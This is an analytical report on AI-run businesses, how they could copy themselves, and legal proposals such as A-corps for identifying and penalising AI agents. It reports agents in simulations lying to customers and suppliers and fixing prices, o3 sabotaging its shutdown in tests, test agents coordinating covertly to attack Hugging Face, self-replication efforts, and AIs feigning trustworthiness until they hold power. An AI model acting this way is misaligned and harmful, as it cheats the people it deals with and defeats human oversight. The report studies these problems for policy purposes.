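Opus 4.6 reached its record score partly by dishonest means. It told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, tried to coordinate prices with competitors and lied to suppliers about how much it had bought before. Andon Labs reported similar conduct from Opus 4.7 and from Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model. In May the company found none of these lies in Opus 4.8, but that model still fixed prices. In one run it joined a price-fixing agreement and raised the price of its main drinks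 by about 34%, and it frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

The best figures on how often AI agents fix prices come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if both models were equally prone to collude. The results are stronger evidence that both models collude often than that Fable 5 does so more. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization".

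In the July contest, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other models to charge at least $2.15 for a bottle that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Vending Times counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 also made up bids from suppliers and ignored complaints about refunds, TechRepublic reports. Days before these results came out, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Good results on a developer's general tests evidently do not guarantee that a model will run a business honestly.

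An agent can also do well without cheating. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude. It still finished ahead of Fable 5, the only one of the three that proposed collusion. GPT-5.5 had earlier beaten Opus 4.7 without deception, according to Distill Intelligence.

These models may well behave better in a real company. They often recognise that they are in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. Their instructions also put them under strong pressure. The Arena prompt for Mythos Preview threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety testing. But a careless owner could easily give an agent similar instructions, and an agent that mistook a real business for a test might act the same way.

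Whether the law could deter AI agents depends partly on why they behave well. Opus 4.8 once declined to raise prices with a rival because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs found that it generally refused such offers for fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited ethics. Opus 4.8's reasoning gives some support to Arbel and colleagues' claim that penalties can influence capable agents, but it also suggests that such an agent would collude if it expected nobody to notice. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it, and the company speculates that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm.

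### Leaving a firm alone for months

Vending-Bench shows that an agent can run a simple business through thousands of decisions and end a simulated year with a profit, which no model could do reliably in early 2025. But the simulation contains only the problems its designers included, so an agent never faces an unexpected tax bill or a lawsuit. Because only the final bank balance counts, an agent can also gain by not paying refunds. A real firm would still owe that money after the year ended, and its customers could sue.

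Real shops face unexpected problems, but so far people have been there to deal with them. If nobody had told Claudius about the onion law, it would probably have signed the contract, and its owner would have learned of the problem much later or not at all. An unattended firm would have nobody to remind it of its own policies, as someone had to remind Luna in August, and no backer to cover its losses. If the two published figures for Andon Market measure the same thing, the shop lost roughly $6,000 a month between late April and September. At that rate its money would run out in the summer of 2027, well before the lease ends. An agent designed to pay for its own computing could not have done so from the shop's sales.

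Yet Andon Market is probably a harder test than most AI-run companies would face. Software is badly suited to running a business with shelves, clerks and a high rent, and an owner with a free choice would pick one that operates entirely online, as Skyfall intends to. No published trial has left an agent alone with an entirely online business for months. An owner who starts many companies can also afford for most of them to fail if each loses little money. Larkfield's agent spent $1,000 on each of its subsidiaries, whereas Andon Market had used up about $40,000 by September.

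## How AI-run companies could multiply

Turning one AI-run company into two requires copying its software, registering a second legal entity, and building a working business with its own money, accounts and customers. Copying the software is easy, and registering a company takes a little longer. Building the business is much harder because banks, suppliers and customers can all refuse to deal with it.

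| What somebody copies | Cost | Time | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Computing, from about $1 per hour of running | Minutes | Model provider, server company |
| Legal entity | Filing fee, usually a few hundred dollars or less, and often a yearly charge | Usually days | State registry, registered agent |
| Working business | Starting money, stock, and losses until it pays its way | Weeks or months | Banks, suppliers, sales platforms, customers |

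### Software, legal entity and business

Human firms are bad at copying themselves. *What fully automated firms will look like* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that companies consist of people, who can't be duplicated. The owner of an AI-run firm could copy a good manager, or a whole team of agents that has worked well together. The essay puts the cost of each extra copy at pennies.

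Running the copy costs more than making it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a model whose developer reports that it costs about $1 an hour to run, or about $720 a month for an agent that runs continuously. People other than the owner may also make copies. A forum post, *the capitalist agent*, describes a hypothetical case in which one firm's complete set of business agents leaks to the public and everyone tries to start an AI-run business.

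Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware's certificate for a new LLC requires little more than the name and address of a registered agent, who accepts legal papers on the company's behalf. Wyoming's requirements are similar, and neither state asks for the owner's name. The trade publication Reworked points out that a person still has to register the business and open its bank account, but one person can do this many times, like the nominee directors LoPucki described.

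Banks are stricter. Before lending to an LLC, a bank checks that the company exists, finds out who manages it and contacts those people to confirm their authority, according to Arbel and colleagues. This can involve phone calls, notarized documents or a meeting. An agent can avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, because whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money in it. Qu and colleagues list several sellers of AI models and server space that accept cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency may be enough for an agent that sells only digital services, but a firm that sells phone chargers will probably need a bank account to pay its suppliers and take card payments.

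Copying a company does not copy its customers. When Larkfield's agent opens a second charger company, the new brand has no reviews or regular buyers, and it will take some of its sales from the first.

### A simple growth model

Whether the number of firms grows depends on two monthly rates. Let *b* be the number of new firms that each existing firm can pay for in a month, which is its reinvested profit divided by the cost of starting a firm. Let *d* be the share of firms that fail in a month. If there are *N* firms this month, next month there will be

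*N* × (1 + *b* − *d*)

The number of firms grows if *b* is greater than *d* and shrinks if *b* is smaller. The figures below are invented, and each row starts with 100 firms.

| Reinvested profit per firm per month | Cost of starting a firm | *b* | *d* | Firms after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,000 | 30% | 10% | about 892 |
| $80 | $1,000 | 8% | 10% | about 78 |
| $300 | $10,000 | 3% | 10% | about 42 |

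In the first row, 100 firms make $30,000 in a month and spend it on 30 new firms. Ten old firms fail, which leaves 120, and these grow at the same rate the next month. If each firm makes only $80 a month, 100 firms can afford eight new ones while ten fail. At a start-up cost of $1,000 and a monthly failure rate of 10%, firms break even at a profit of $100 each a month, so a small change in profit around that point determines whether they spread or die out.

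The third row shows what might happen if a government required every new firm to have $10,000. The firms are as profitable as in the first row, but their number falls by more than half. This assumes that the $10,000 is lost when a firm fails. If the owner could move the money into a replacement, the failures would cost nothing, and 100 firms would become about 143. A capital requirement therefore slows growth much less if owners can recover the capital when a firm closes.

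The model also assumes that each new firm earns as much as the old ones from its first month. With the first row's figures, there would be about 7,950 firms after two years. Long before then, the firms would probably be competing for the same customers, which would reduce profits and slow or stop growth.

Qu and colleagues set similar conditions for agents that support themselves without a company. An agent's expected income must cover the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. To survive efforts to remove it, it must also start new copies faster than others shut them down. They concede there is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. One builder reported that an agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At a dollar an hour, a week of computing costs $168, so such an agent would have $32 left each week and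 need about seven months to save $1,000 for a copy.

A company that copies itself without earning income only divides its money among the copies. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, tested this with a network of rented servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server holds Bitcoin and follows fixed rules, without AI. Every twelve hours it may renew its lease, pay for a child server or, when it is nearly out of money, send what remains to whichever other server has the most. They ran the actual program on simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the network grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and all had expired by day 153. The same €10,000 would have kept a single server running for more than eight years.

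In a second run, the servers received a simulated income. Over 510 days the network had 268 births and 190 deaths, and after the initial growth it stayed at roughly 40 to 80 servers. But Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half the payments. The run therefore shows that the copying works when money is plentiful, but not that real users would pay enough.

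### Automaton

In February 2026, a developer known as Sigil released Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software meant to do something similar with AI agents. Its documentation describes it as the first AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve". When an automaton first starts, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and begins following an instruction from its creator. It has to pay for its own computing. When its credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and when the credit runs out, it stops.

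A successful automaton can create a child by renting another virtual machine, putting money into a new wallet, writing the child's first instruction and leaving it to run. Every child inherits three rules. The first forbids harming humans and takes priority over the agent's own survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living by honest work. The third forbids deception but lets the agent keep its reasoning private from strangers. The documentation also describes a command that lets the creator add funds, so an agent that earns nothing can keep running for as long as somebody pays.

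There is little evidence that automatons can support themselves. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reports that users registered more than 18,000 agents within days. Speculators also briefly pushed the value of a related cryptocurrency above $11 million. These figures show interest in the project, but registering an agent doesn't mean it earned anything.

The most detailed account is a blog post, Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, which says its author is an agent named Fortune Cat running on Conway's servers. After more than 230 hours, the agent had created 371 child agents, all of which had stopped, and had $7.61 of credit left. The post lists ways to earn money but gives no figure for income, and it ends by asking readers for tips. The child agents were short-lived workers with set tasks, so the fact that they stopped is little guide to how long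 an independent child business would last. If the account is accurate, an agent can start hundreds of others, but the post gives no evidence that any of them paid for themselves.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* offers even weaker evidence. It retells the story of a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Five failed and one survived, but six agents are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

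An automaton does not need a company. It copies its software and passes on some of its money but creates no legal entity, so a dissatisfied customer would have to find the creator in order to sue. It is also less independent than its documentation suggests. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that such agents mostly rely on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies and Conway, which supplies the servers, could refuse to serve them. Buterin also thought the agents were producing "slop" instead of solving useful problems, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* strongly criticizes the project's design but accepts that current versions probably can't do serious harm.

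### Tests of self-replication

AI safety researchers test for a more demanding kind of copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the code and software it needs to run.

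AI models' results on self-replication tests have improved quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models can now break into computers and copy themselves without human help. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute, whose measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no agent try to replicate spontaneously. Agents in other controlled tests have tried to replicate, but usually only when something specific in the situation prompted them.

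It is less clear whether an agent could keep this up outside a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly at other parts of the task. It judged that the systems of early 2026 could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", finding one 2025 study weakly in favor and another weakly against. Neither study showed an agent replicating for a sustained period while getting its own resources and avoiding detection. Both are from 2025, so the rating may understate what the newest models can do.

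These tests are too strict for AI-run companies because a business that rents its model would need its own copy of the weights only if every provider refused to serve it. They are also too lenient, because a copied agent passes as soon as it runs, whereas a copied business also has to find customers. The absence of spontaneous attempts is not very reassuring for these companies, since an owner who wants more of them can tell the agent to start them.

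### Human funding in place of profit

In the growth model, firms pay for their own copies, but a person with enough money could pay instead. In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, Steve Byrnes argues that one such person is enough to change the outcome, even if most founders stay in charge of their businesses and ask AI only for advice, as many people expect. That person could ask why they should create one great business "when I can instead create 100,000 great businesses simultaneously". Byrnes doesn't predict an economy of AI-founded firms, because he thinks it more likely that AI will kill or disempower humanity first.

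The same invented figures give a rough idea of the cost. At $1,000 each, 100,000 firms would cost $100 million to start. If 10% failed every month and the rest reinvested nothing, the owner would have to spend $10 million a month to replace the 10,000 that failed. If each firm reinvested $80, the firms could pay for 8,000 of the replacements, and the owner's bill would fall to $2 million a month. The number of firms would then hold steady for as long as the owner kept paying, and they would slowly die out if the owner stopped.

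An owner's most likely reason to keep paying would be the hope that a few firms will do extremely well, which is how venture capitalists already invest. The simulated servers showed a similar pattern. Most expired within 80 days, but a few rich ones lasted for hundreds of days and kept producing children. An owner who copied only the best firms might also raise the average profit until the firms no longer needed outside money.

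Byrnes's argument is about businesses, though, and a business does not have to be a separate legal entity. The same person could run 100,000 product lines inside one company.

### Reasons to stay in one company

In a single footnote, Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry that AIs would form a new A-corp (their proposed type of company) for every copy. They argue that having to register and fund each A-corp would create friction, and that having so many would get in the way of running the business. They point out that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. They also argue that copying has an opportunity cost, because an agent can't use money it has given to a copy.

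The cost of registration is the weakest part of this reply. A fee of a few hundred dollars would be an obstacle for a firm that makes $80 a month, but not for an owner with $100 million to spend. Capital is a bigger obstacle if the law or the firm's trading partners require it. The opportunity cost matters only if the original firm could use the money equally well. If Larkfield already reaches every charger buyer it can, another $1,000 is better spent on a different business.

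The comparison with AT&T is stronger, although part of it may not apply to AI. Millions of subsidiaries would need millions of sets of accounts and tax returns, which agents could prepare cheaply. But AT&T also benefits from a well-known name and a long credit history, and it can move money between departments without a contract. A thousand small companies would each have to earn the trust of banks and customers. *What fully automated firms will look like* also expects AI to make firms larger, although it doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy.

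Ordinary commercial reasons therefore favor one company with many agents. An owner will choose many companies when it is useful to keep them separate, for example to protect one firm from another's debts, leave a bad reputation behind, or get around limits on each seller. Fortune Cat wrote that the site it publishes on allows two articles a day. Ten separate publishers could post twenty. The friction reply is a good answer to the idea that companies would multiply for no particular reason, but it is much weaker when an owner has a reason.

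### Which firms would spread

Once firms can copy themselves, some types will become more common than others without anyone planning it, if copies inherit their parent's way of doing business and the differences between firms affect how fast they copy themselves or how often they fail. Automaton's documentation endorses this idea and says that selection pressure will determine which lineages survive.

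The firms that spread fastest may not be the ones that serve customers best. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful firm makes $300 a month, pays its owner $200 and reinvests $100, and that 5% of careful firms fail each month. A hasty firm has less satisfied customers and makes only $200, but it reinvests everything, and 10% of hasty firms fail each month. If a new firm costs $1,000, then in two years 100 careful firms grow to about 323, while 100 hasty firms grow to about 985. Hasty firms then make up about three quarters of the total, even though they earn less and fail twice as often.

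Dogariu and Pouwelse built a version of this contest into their servers. Each server inherited a level of caution, with small random changes, that determined how much money it kept in reserve before paying for a child. When income was available, the less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster. When income stopped, the more cautious servers did not survive better, although Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected them to. Even so, by day 450 the less cautious servers made up only about 40% of the network, and the most cautious about 43%.

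Conway's documentation assumes that selection will reward good service, because an agent survives only on work that others "voluntarily pay for". This assumption is reasonable where customers can judge what they are buying, return if they like it and remember the seller's name. It fails if they buy only once, or if the harm falls on somebody else, such as the neighbors of a family whose charger catches fire. Low start-up costs make this worse, because an owner who can start a new company for $1,000 can also abandon a bad reputation for that amount.

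Selection also depends on where the money comes from. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied Spore.fun, an earlier experiment in which AI agents on a blockchain reproduced and competed. Qu and colleagues say that most such projects rely on a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins, which are joke cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly to speculate. An agent funded this way has to attract speculators but doesn't need to be useful to anybody. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent seeking steady income may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. If that agent can copy itself, its copies inherit what it learned.

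COAI Research fears that selection will stop serving people altogether once agents mostly buy from other agents. For now, a human usually pays at the end of the chain, and owners have good reason to replace an agent that wastes their money. The concern is more serious for agents without an owner.

Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic about selection. They argue that A-corps with poor internal control would waste their money and fail, leaving those that pursue consistent goals. That may be right, but a company can pursue a consistent goal and still treat its customers badly.

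Owners can push selection in a different direction by closing firms that lose money and copying those that earn them money. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide an agent's earnings: each copy keeps its own, all copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy passes on part of its surplus. They expect the first versions to be ones that pay the developer, since developers have a reason to build them. In the growth model, an owner who takes half of each firm's $300 profit ends the year with about 180 firms instead of 892. If ownerless firms can find customers, they therefore spread faster than equally profitable firms that pay an owner.

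## Identifying which AI acted and for whom

When copies of one agent run several companies, anyone they harm has to find out which agent acted and for whom. Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to show how hard this can be. A user lets a future version of Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends small, cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the user's home because its network has been using other people's connections, including a defense contractor's, which is a federal crime.

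The user asks Claude what happened. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an AI-powered network-mapping service, and an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved the connection. Nobody admits to sending that agent. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and the other systems deny doing anything wrong.

### Thin identity

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and the human or company it acted for "thin identity". In the story, the FBI would use it to find out who sent build 3847.20b. That could be the user, MeshBoost, or a stranger using MeshBoost to break into home networks. Until investigators know, they can't ask whether the sender was careless or criminal. Banks check their customers' identities for a similar reason, so that the police can trace a suspicious payment to a person.

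Courts already rely on thin identity. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the law currently handles AI by tracing each action to a legal person and ultimately to humans. The paper cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. The airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. The chatbot was on Air Canada's own website, so nobody doubted whose it was.

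Many cases will be harder because people have reasons to stay hidden. Criminals already hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries, and Arbel and colleagues say it is "millions of times easier" to start another AI agent than to steal an identity or set up a company. They add that even an honest user would rather not have an agent's actions traced to them, since any action might lead to a lawsuit.

### Thick identity

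Finding the human owner may not be enough, because the owner may be dead, abroad or broke. Even a rich owner may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if the law could punish Walmart when an employee went on a killing spree, but could never punish the employee. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but only the employee knows what they are planning and can choose not to do it.

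On this view, AI agents present the same problem because no human fully knows their goals. An agent's goals depend on its training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while it works. An owner who checked every decision would lose most of the benefit of using an agent. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law sometimes needs to penalise the agent itself, for example by taking money it would otherwise use.

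To identify which AI acted, a court has to know where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues call this boundary "thick identity", and explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can take them. The law should treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second, where it has to punish both.

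Experiments can help show whether copies of an AI resemble the first pair of twins or the second. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 early test runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models care about their copies. However, the message also made the shutdown sound more final, which alone could explain the result.

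### Why agents are hard to count

The home-network story illustrates most of the difficulties. The seventeen copies began with the same goals, but each received its own task and built up its own memory. Agents based on different companies' models worked together closely enough to look like a single actor. Some existed for only a few minutes. Conversely, a long-running agent's model, instructions and memory may all change over the years until nothing of the original remains. If somebody copies an agent halfway through a job, either version could equally be considered the one that started it. Investigators cannot resolve these questions by inspecting the model, because nobody can yet read an AI's goals from the numbers that make it up.

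In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) points out that "an AI" can mean a model, one running instance of it, or a persona that many models share. He argues that none of these meanings explains who a deal with an AI would bind, and suggests thinking of AIs that act together as an organisation.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an outside evaluator, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent named itself PHASEONE10841. A second agent with the same task chose a similar name, became the first one's designated successor, and gave out hundreds of assignments.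 Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work from this successor, directly or through other agents.

Thin identity was easy to establish because OpenAI had started every agent, but thick identity was not easy to establish. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group, which suggests a single collective agent. But each also had its own task to pass, and many never joined the attack. A court that wanted to penalise "the agent responsible" could count one agent, 700 agents or 1,200.

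### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid this counting problem by having the law deal with a company instead, the A-corp that humans would own and AIs would run. It would work like this:

1. One or more identified humans register the A-corp as its owners. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only when the public record shows the new owner, as with land.
2. The A-corp receives a unique number. It holds property, makes contracts, sues and can be sued in its own name.
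3. The owner gives an AI manager the A-corp's master key, a secret code for signing documents digitally.
4. The manager can issue tokens to other AIs. Each token gives a limited permission, such as reading email or spending up to $100, and the manager can revoke it.
5. A public register lists a matching public key. Anybody dealing with the A-corp can use it to check a signature, but cannot use it to sign.

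An action has legal effect on the A-corp only if it carries a valid signature, and every action that carries one counts as the A-corp's own. A human-run company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting outside their job, but an A-corp could not use this defense, because the law would not recognise its AIs as separate from it.

The technology already exists. Web browsers check the identity of websites in much the same way, and Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues website certificates, answers more than four billion checks a day. Arbel and colleagues would not use a blockchain because they do not want anonymity or independence from governments, which are its usual attractions.

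They are less clear about whether an owner's identity would stay private. They compare an A-corp's credentials to a credit card, which lets a shop confirm that a payment is valid while the bank keeps the customer's details private unless investigators demand them. But they also want a public record of ownership, where a supplier could presumably look up the owner.

Owners would normally have limited liability. Arbel and colleagues argue that this protection would encourage people to register, and that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they commit fraud or leave a company with too little money. *From Slaves to Synths?* raises an objection to a similar idea. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for its own accidents, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept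 unlimited liability if experience shows that owners need to bear more of the cost.

### Following one purchase

Suppose Dana registers Larkfield as an A-corp and gives her agent the master key. The agent starts a purchasing agent and issues it a token that authorizes it to buy phone accessories for up to $5,000 per order until March 31. The purchasing agent finds 400 chargers at $9 each. It sends the supplier a signed order for $3,600, along with its token.

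The supplier's software finds Larkfield in the register and uses the public key to check the signature. It also confirms that the goods, the price and the date are within the token's limits. Arbel and colleagues expect a check like this to take a fraction of a second. The supplier accepts the order, and Larkfield owes $3,600. If the purchasing agent had tried to buy 600 chargers for $5,400, the check would have failed because the order exceeded the token's limits.

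The purchasing agent then shuts down. Six weeks later, one of the chargers starts the kitchen fire. The family's receipt carries Larkfield's number, which leads to Dana, and the signed order shows which token authorised the purchase. The court does not have to decide whether the purchasing agent and the manager were the same AI. The family can sue Larkfield for whatever it owns, and can ask the court to make Dana pay the rest if she left the company with too little money. If Larkfield's agent opens an eleventh company, that company must also name a human owner.

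However, a signature in the record proves only that somebody used the key. If a thief steals Larkfield's master key and orders $50,000 of chargers, the supplier will see a valid order. Under the rule Arbel and colleagues propose, once the system shows that an A-corp has acted, "that is the end of the story". The rule gives the manager a strong reason to protect the key, but it could also ruin a careful company if its key is stolen, and AI agents are becoming good at breaking into computers.

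### Why A-corps might act as single agents

So far the A-corp solves only the problem of thin identity. Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would develop thick identity without anyone designing it. As in their case for penalties, they start from the premise that an agent can do nothing without money and computing power, which they call the resource constraint thesis. If the law makes A-corps the only practical way for AIs to hold money and computing power, the AI with the master key has good reason to protect those resources.

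That should affect whom the keyholder trusts. In one of their examples, an agent trying to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key, and a copy with instructions to book one to Copenhagen asks for access. If the first agent gives the copy full control, the copy may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight. A sensible keyholder will let the copy do a small task, such as comparing taxi prices, and extend its permissions only if it proves reliable. The copy has reason to accept, because it cannot buy anything by itself.

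Similarly, the founders of human companies share control with people who want the same things, but they can hire a stock clerk who doesn't care about the company's mission because a clerk has little power to change it. Arbel and colleagues even expect some AI workers to receive wages in the form of computing time they can use for their own goals.

A keyholder will sometimes trust the wrong AI, and the two will then compete to spend the A-corp's money until it runs out and the company fails. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to be companies whose most powerful AIs share a goal. Such a company would respond to liability, because paying damages would leave it with less money for that goal. The AIs able to prevent an accident would therefore try to, even if none of them cared about the law.

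Parts of this are plausible. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which readers can watch language models change their decisions as legal penalties change. Opus 4.8's caution about price-fixing is also consistent with the argument. But agents would also have to look after their company's money, which Claudius and its AI chief executive often failed to do. Newer models do this better, but if managers are careless, the approach relies mostly on selection. Selection works only after badly run companies have failed, and some of them will leave customers and suppliers unpaid.

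Another difficulty is that the A-corp's human owner may not want the AI to spend profits on its own goals, and could take out all the money and close the company. An AI that expects this has less reason to protect the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, and reply that an owner might choose to let a successful AI keep some of the money as a kind of salary. This would strengthen the AI's incentive, but at the owner's expense.

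### Agents outside the system

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI that avoided these incentives by never joining an A-corp would struggle to do business, because a company that sells computing power would rather deal with a customer it can sue. They add that a model that copies itself into a secret folder does nothing until somebody provides the means to run it, like DNA in a test tube.

Qu and colleagues' list of sellers that accept cryptocurrency suggests that an agent can already find some of what it needs without identifying itself. An agent can also use resources it doesn't own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and did not need to buy anything, so a threat to confiscate their money would have done little to deter them.

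Arbel and colleagues accept that a voluntary system would fail, and they give four reasons for eventually making registration compulsory:

- Many victims never choose to deal with an AI. A pedestrian cannot ask a self-driving car for its credentials before it hits them.
- An agent can lie about which A-corp it belongs to, or present false credentials.
- Some customers and suppliers want secrecy too, such as money launderers.
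- Others would prefer not to know, because checking costs money and might lose them a sale.

The law would therefore require AI agents that take significant actions in public to act through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the financial system, and presenting false credentials could be a crime. A milder version of the law would cover only risky fields, such as finance and healthcare.

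LoPucki warned that founders would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues think that countries can counter this by controlling access to what agents need, especially American customers and computing power. A large country could start alone and recognise foreign A-corps that met its standards. Controlling access is more promising than regulating company charters alone, because a firm can change where it registers more easily than it can do without American customers.

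An agent could avoid the system by pretending to be human, since humans who buy things for themselves would face no new checks. This gap seems serious. A seller of phone chargers, for example, would have trouble telling an agent from a human. Closing the gap would mean checking every customer, or at least those who make large or unusual purchases, and deciding whether a human who approves an agent's order with one click is buying for themselves.

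### Goals shared across A-corps

The twins example also shows a problem with the A-corp itself. Arbel and colleagues say their system could govern AIs that care about their copies, "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp". But the copies that run Larkfield's subsidiaries are in different companies. If every copy aims to make money for the whole group, like the twins who are happy when either one succeeds, a penalty on one company may not deter any of them.

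In an invented example, ten A-corps start with $1,000 each, and each saves $200 by using a cheap, unsafe supplier. One charger causes a fire, and the family wins $60,000. The A-corp that sold the charger loses all of its $1,200. The other nine still have $10,800 between them, which is more than the $10,000 the group started with. If a single A-corp had held all the money, it would have had $12,000 after the savings and lost all of it, so the same agents with the same goals would have had a good reason to avoid the unsafe supplier.

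Arbel and colleagues expect few groups like this, because each company costs money to set up and fund. They also promise a reply to the objection that criminals could escape by switching identities, but they don't give one in the part of the article that answers objections. Their system would still help in this example, because the public record would show that Dana owns all ten companies, and a court could decide to treat them as one. But this depends on the companies having the same human owner. If the copies served ten different owners and cooperated anyway, the record would show ten unrelated businesses.

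The price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulations suggests that agents in separate businesses can cooperate without sharing all their goals if they expect to gain more from cooperating than they will lose in penalties.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Taking money from an agent deters it only if it expects to need the money later. The resource constraint thesis treats money as a means to an end, so an agent that can achieve its goal in one act has no use for money afterward. A lawsuit in January would do little to deter an agent whose task ends on December 31. If the act has already killed many people, confiscation also comes too late to prevent those deaths.

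AI safety researchers also worry that an AI might behave well only until it has enough power to stop pretending. An A-corp could help such an AI by giving it money and a legal way to acquire more. Arbel and colleagues reply that the AI would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if it does so where the authorities can see and seize them. An AI that can get rich lawfully also has less to gain from breaking the law. They expect law-abiding A-corps to help stop a rogue one, because law-abiding A-corps benefit from trade and order. They also expect A-corps to develop tools for monitoring their own AIs, which humans could use too.

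The point about visibility is somewhat persuasive, because a register would give investigators a list of what a suspect company owned and which permissions it had issued. But the other replies apply mainly to an AI that expects to keep trading. An AI that pretends to be trustworthy would also have the same permissions and clean record as an honest one until it acted. Arbel and colleagues concede that A-corps cannot solve the whole problem. They also promise to address "catastrophic one-shot harms", but no section of their article does so, and these replies come closest. Preventing such harms would require limits on what an A-corp can do, such as keeping AI out of critical sectors, which they suggest lawmakers could do.

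### Proving what an AI-run company intended

Even if investigators know which company acted, prosecutors may not be able to convict it. In American law, a corporation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, and for many crimes the prosecutor has to prove what the employee intended. Larkfield has no employees. The signed order shows that Larkfield bought the chargers, but not whether any of its agents knew the chargers would overheat.

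Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre see this as a major obstacle to prosecuting M-corps. Evidence of intent would be in the agents' reasoning logs, the text models produce as they work through a problem, and these could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms harder for people to read, which researchers call "neuralese".

The Hugging Face attack shows how much work an investigation can take. To help METR learn why the agents did it, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read it all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They first thought PHASEONE was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. METR concluded that the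 agents seemed mainly interested in learning how OpenAI's test would score them, and less interested in stealing the answers.

The investigation used about $400,000 of AI computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. Reviewing a million logs of that length would cost about $300 million at that rate. Most business records would be much shorter, and prosecutors could search for the relevant weeks or take a sample, as they do with company email. Still, few prosecutors could spend even $400,000 on a case about phone chargers.

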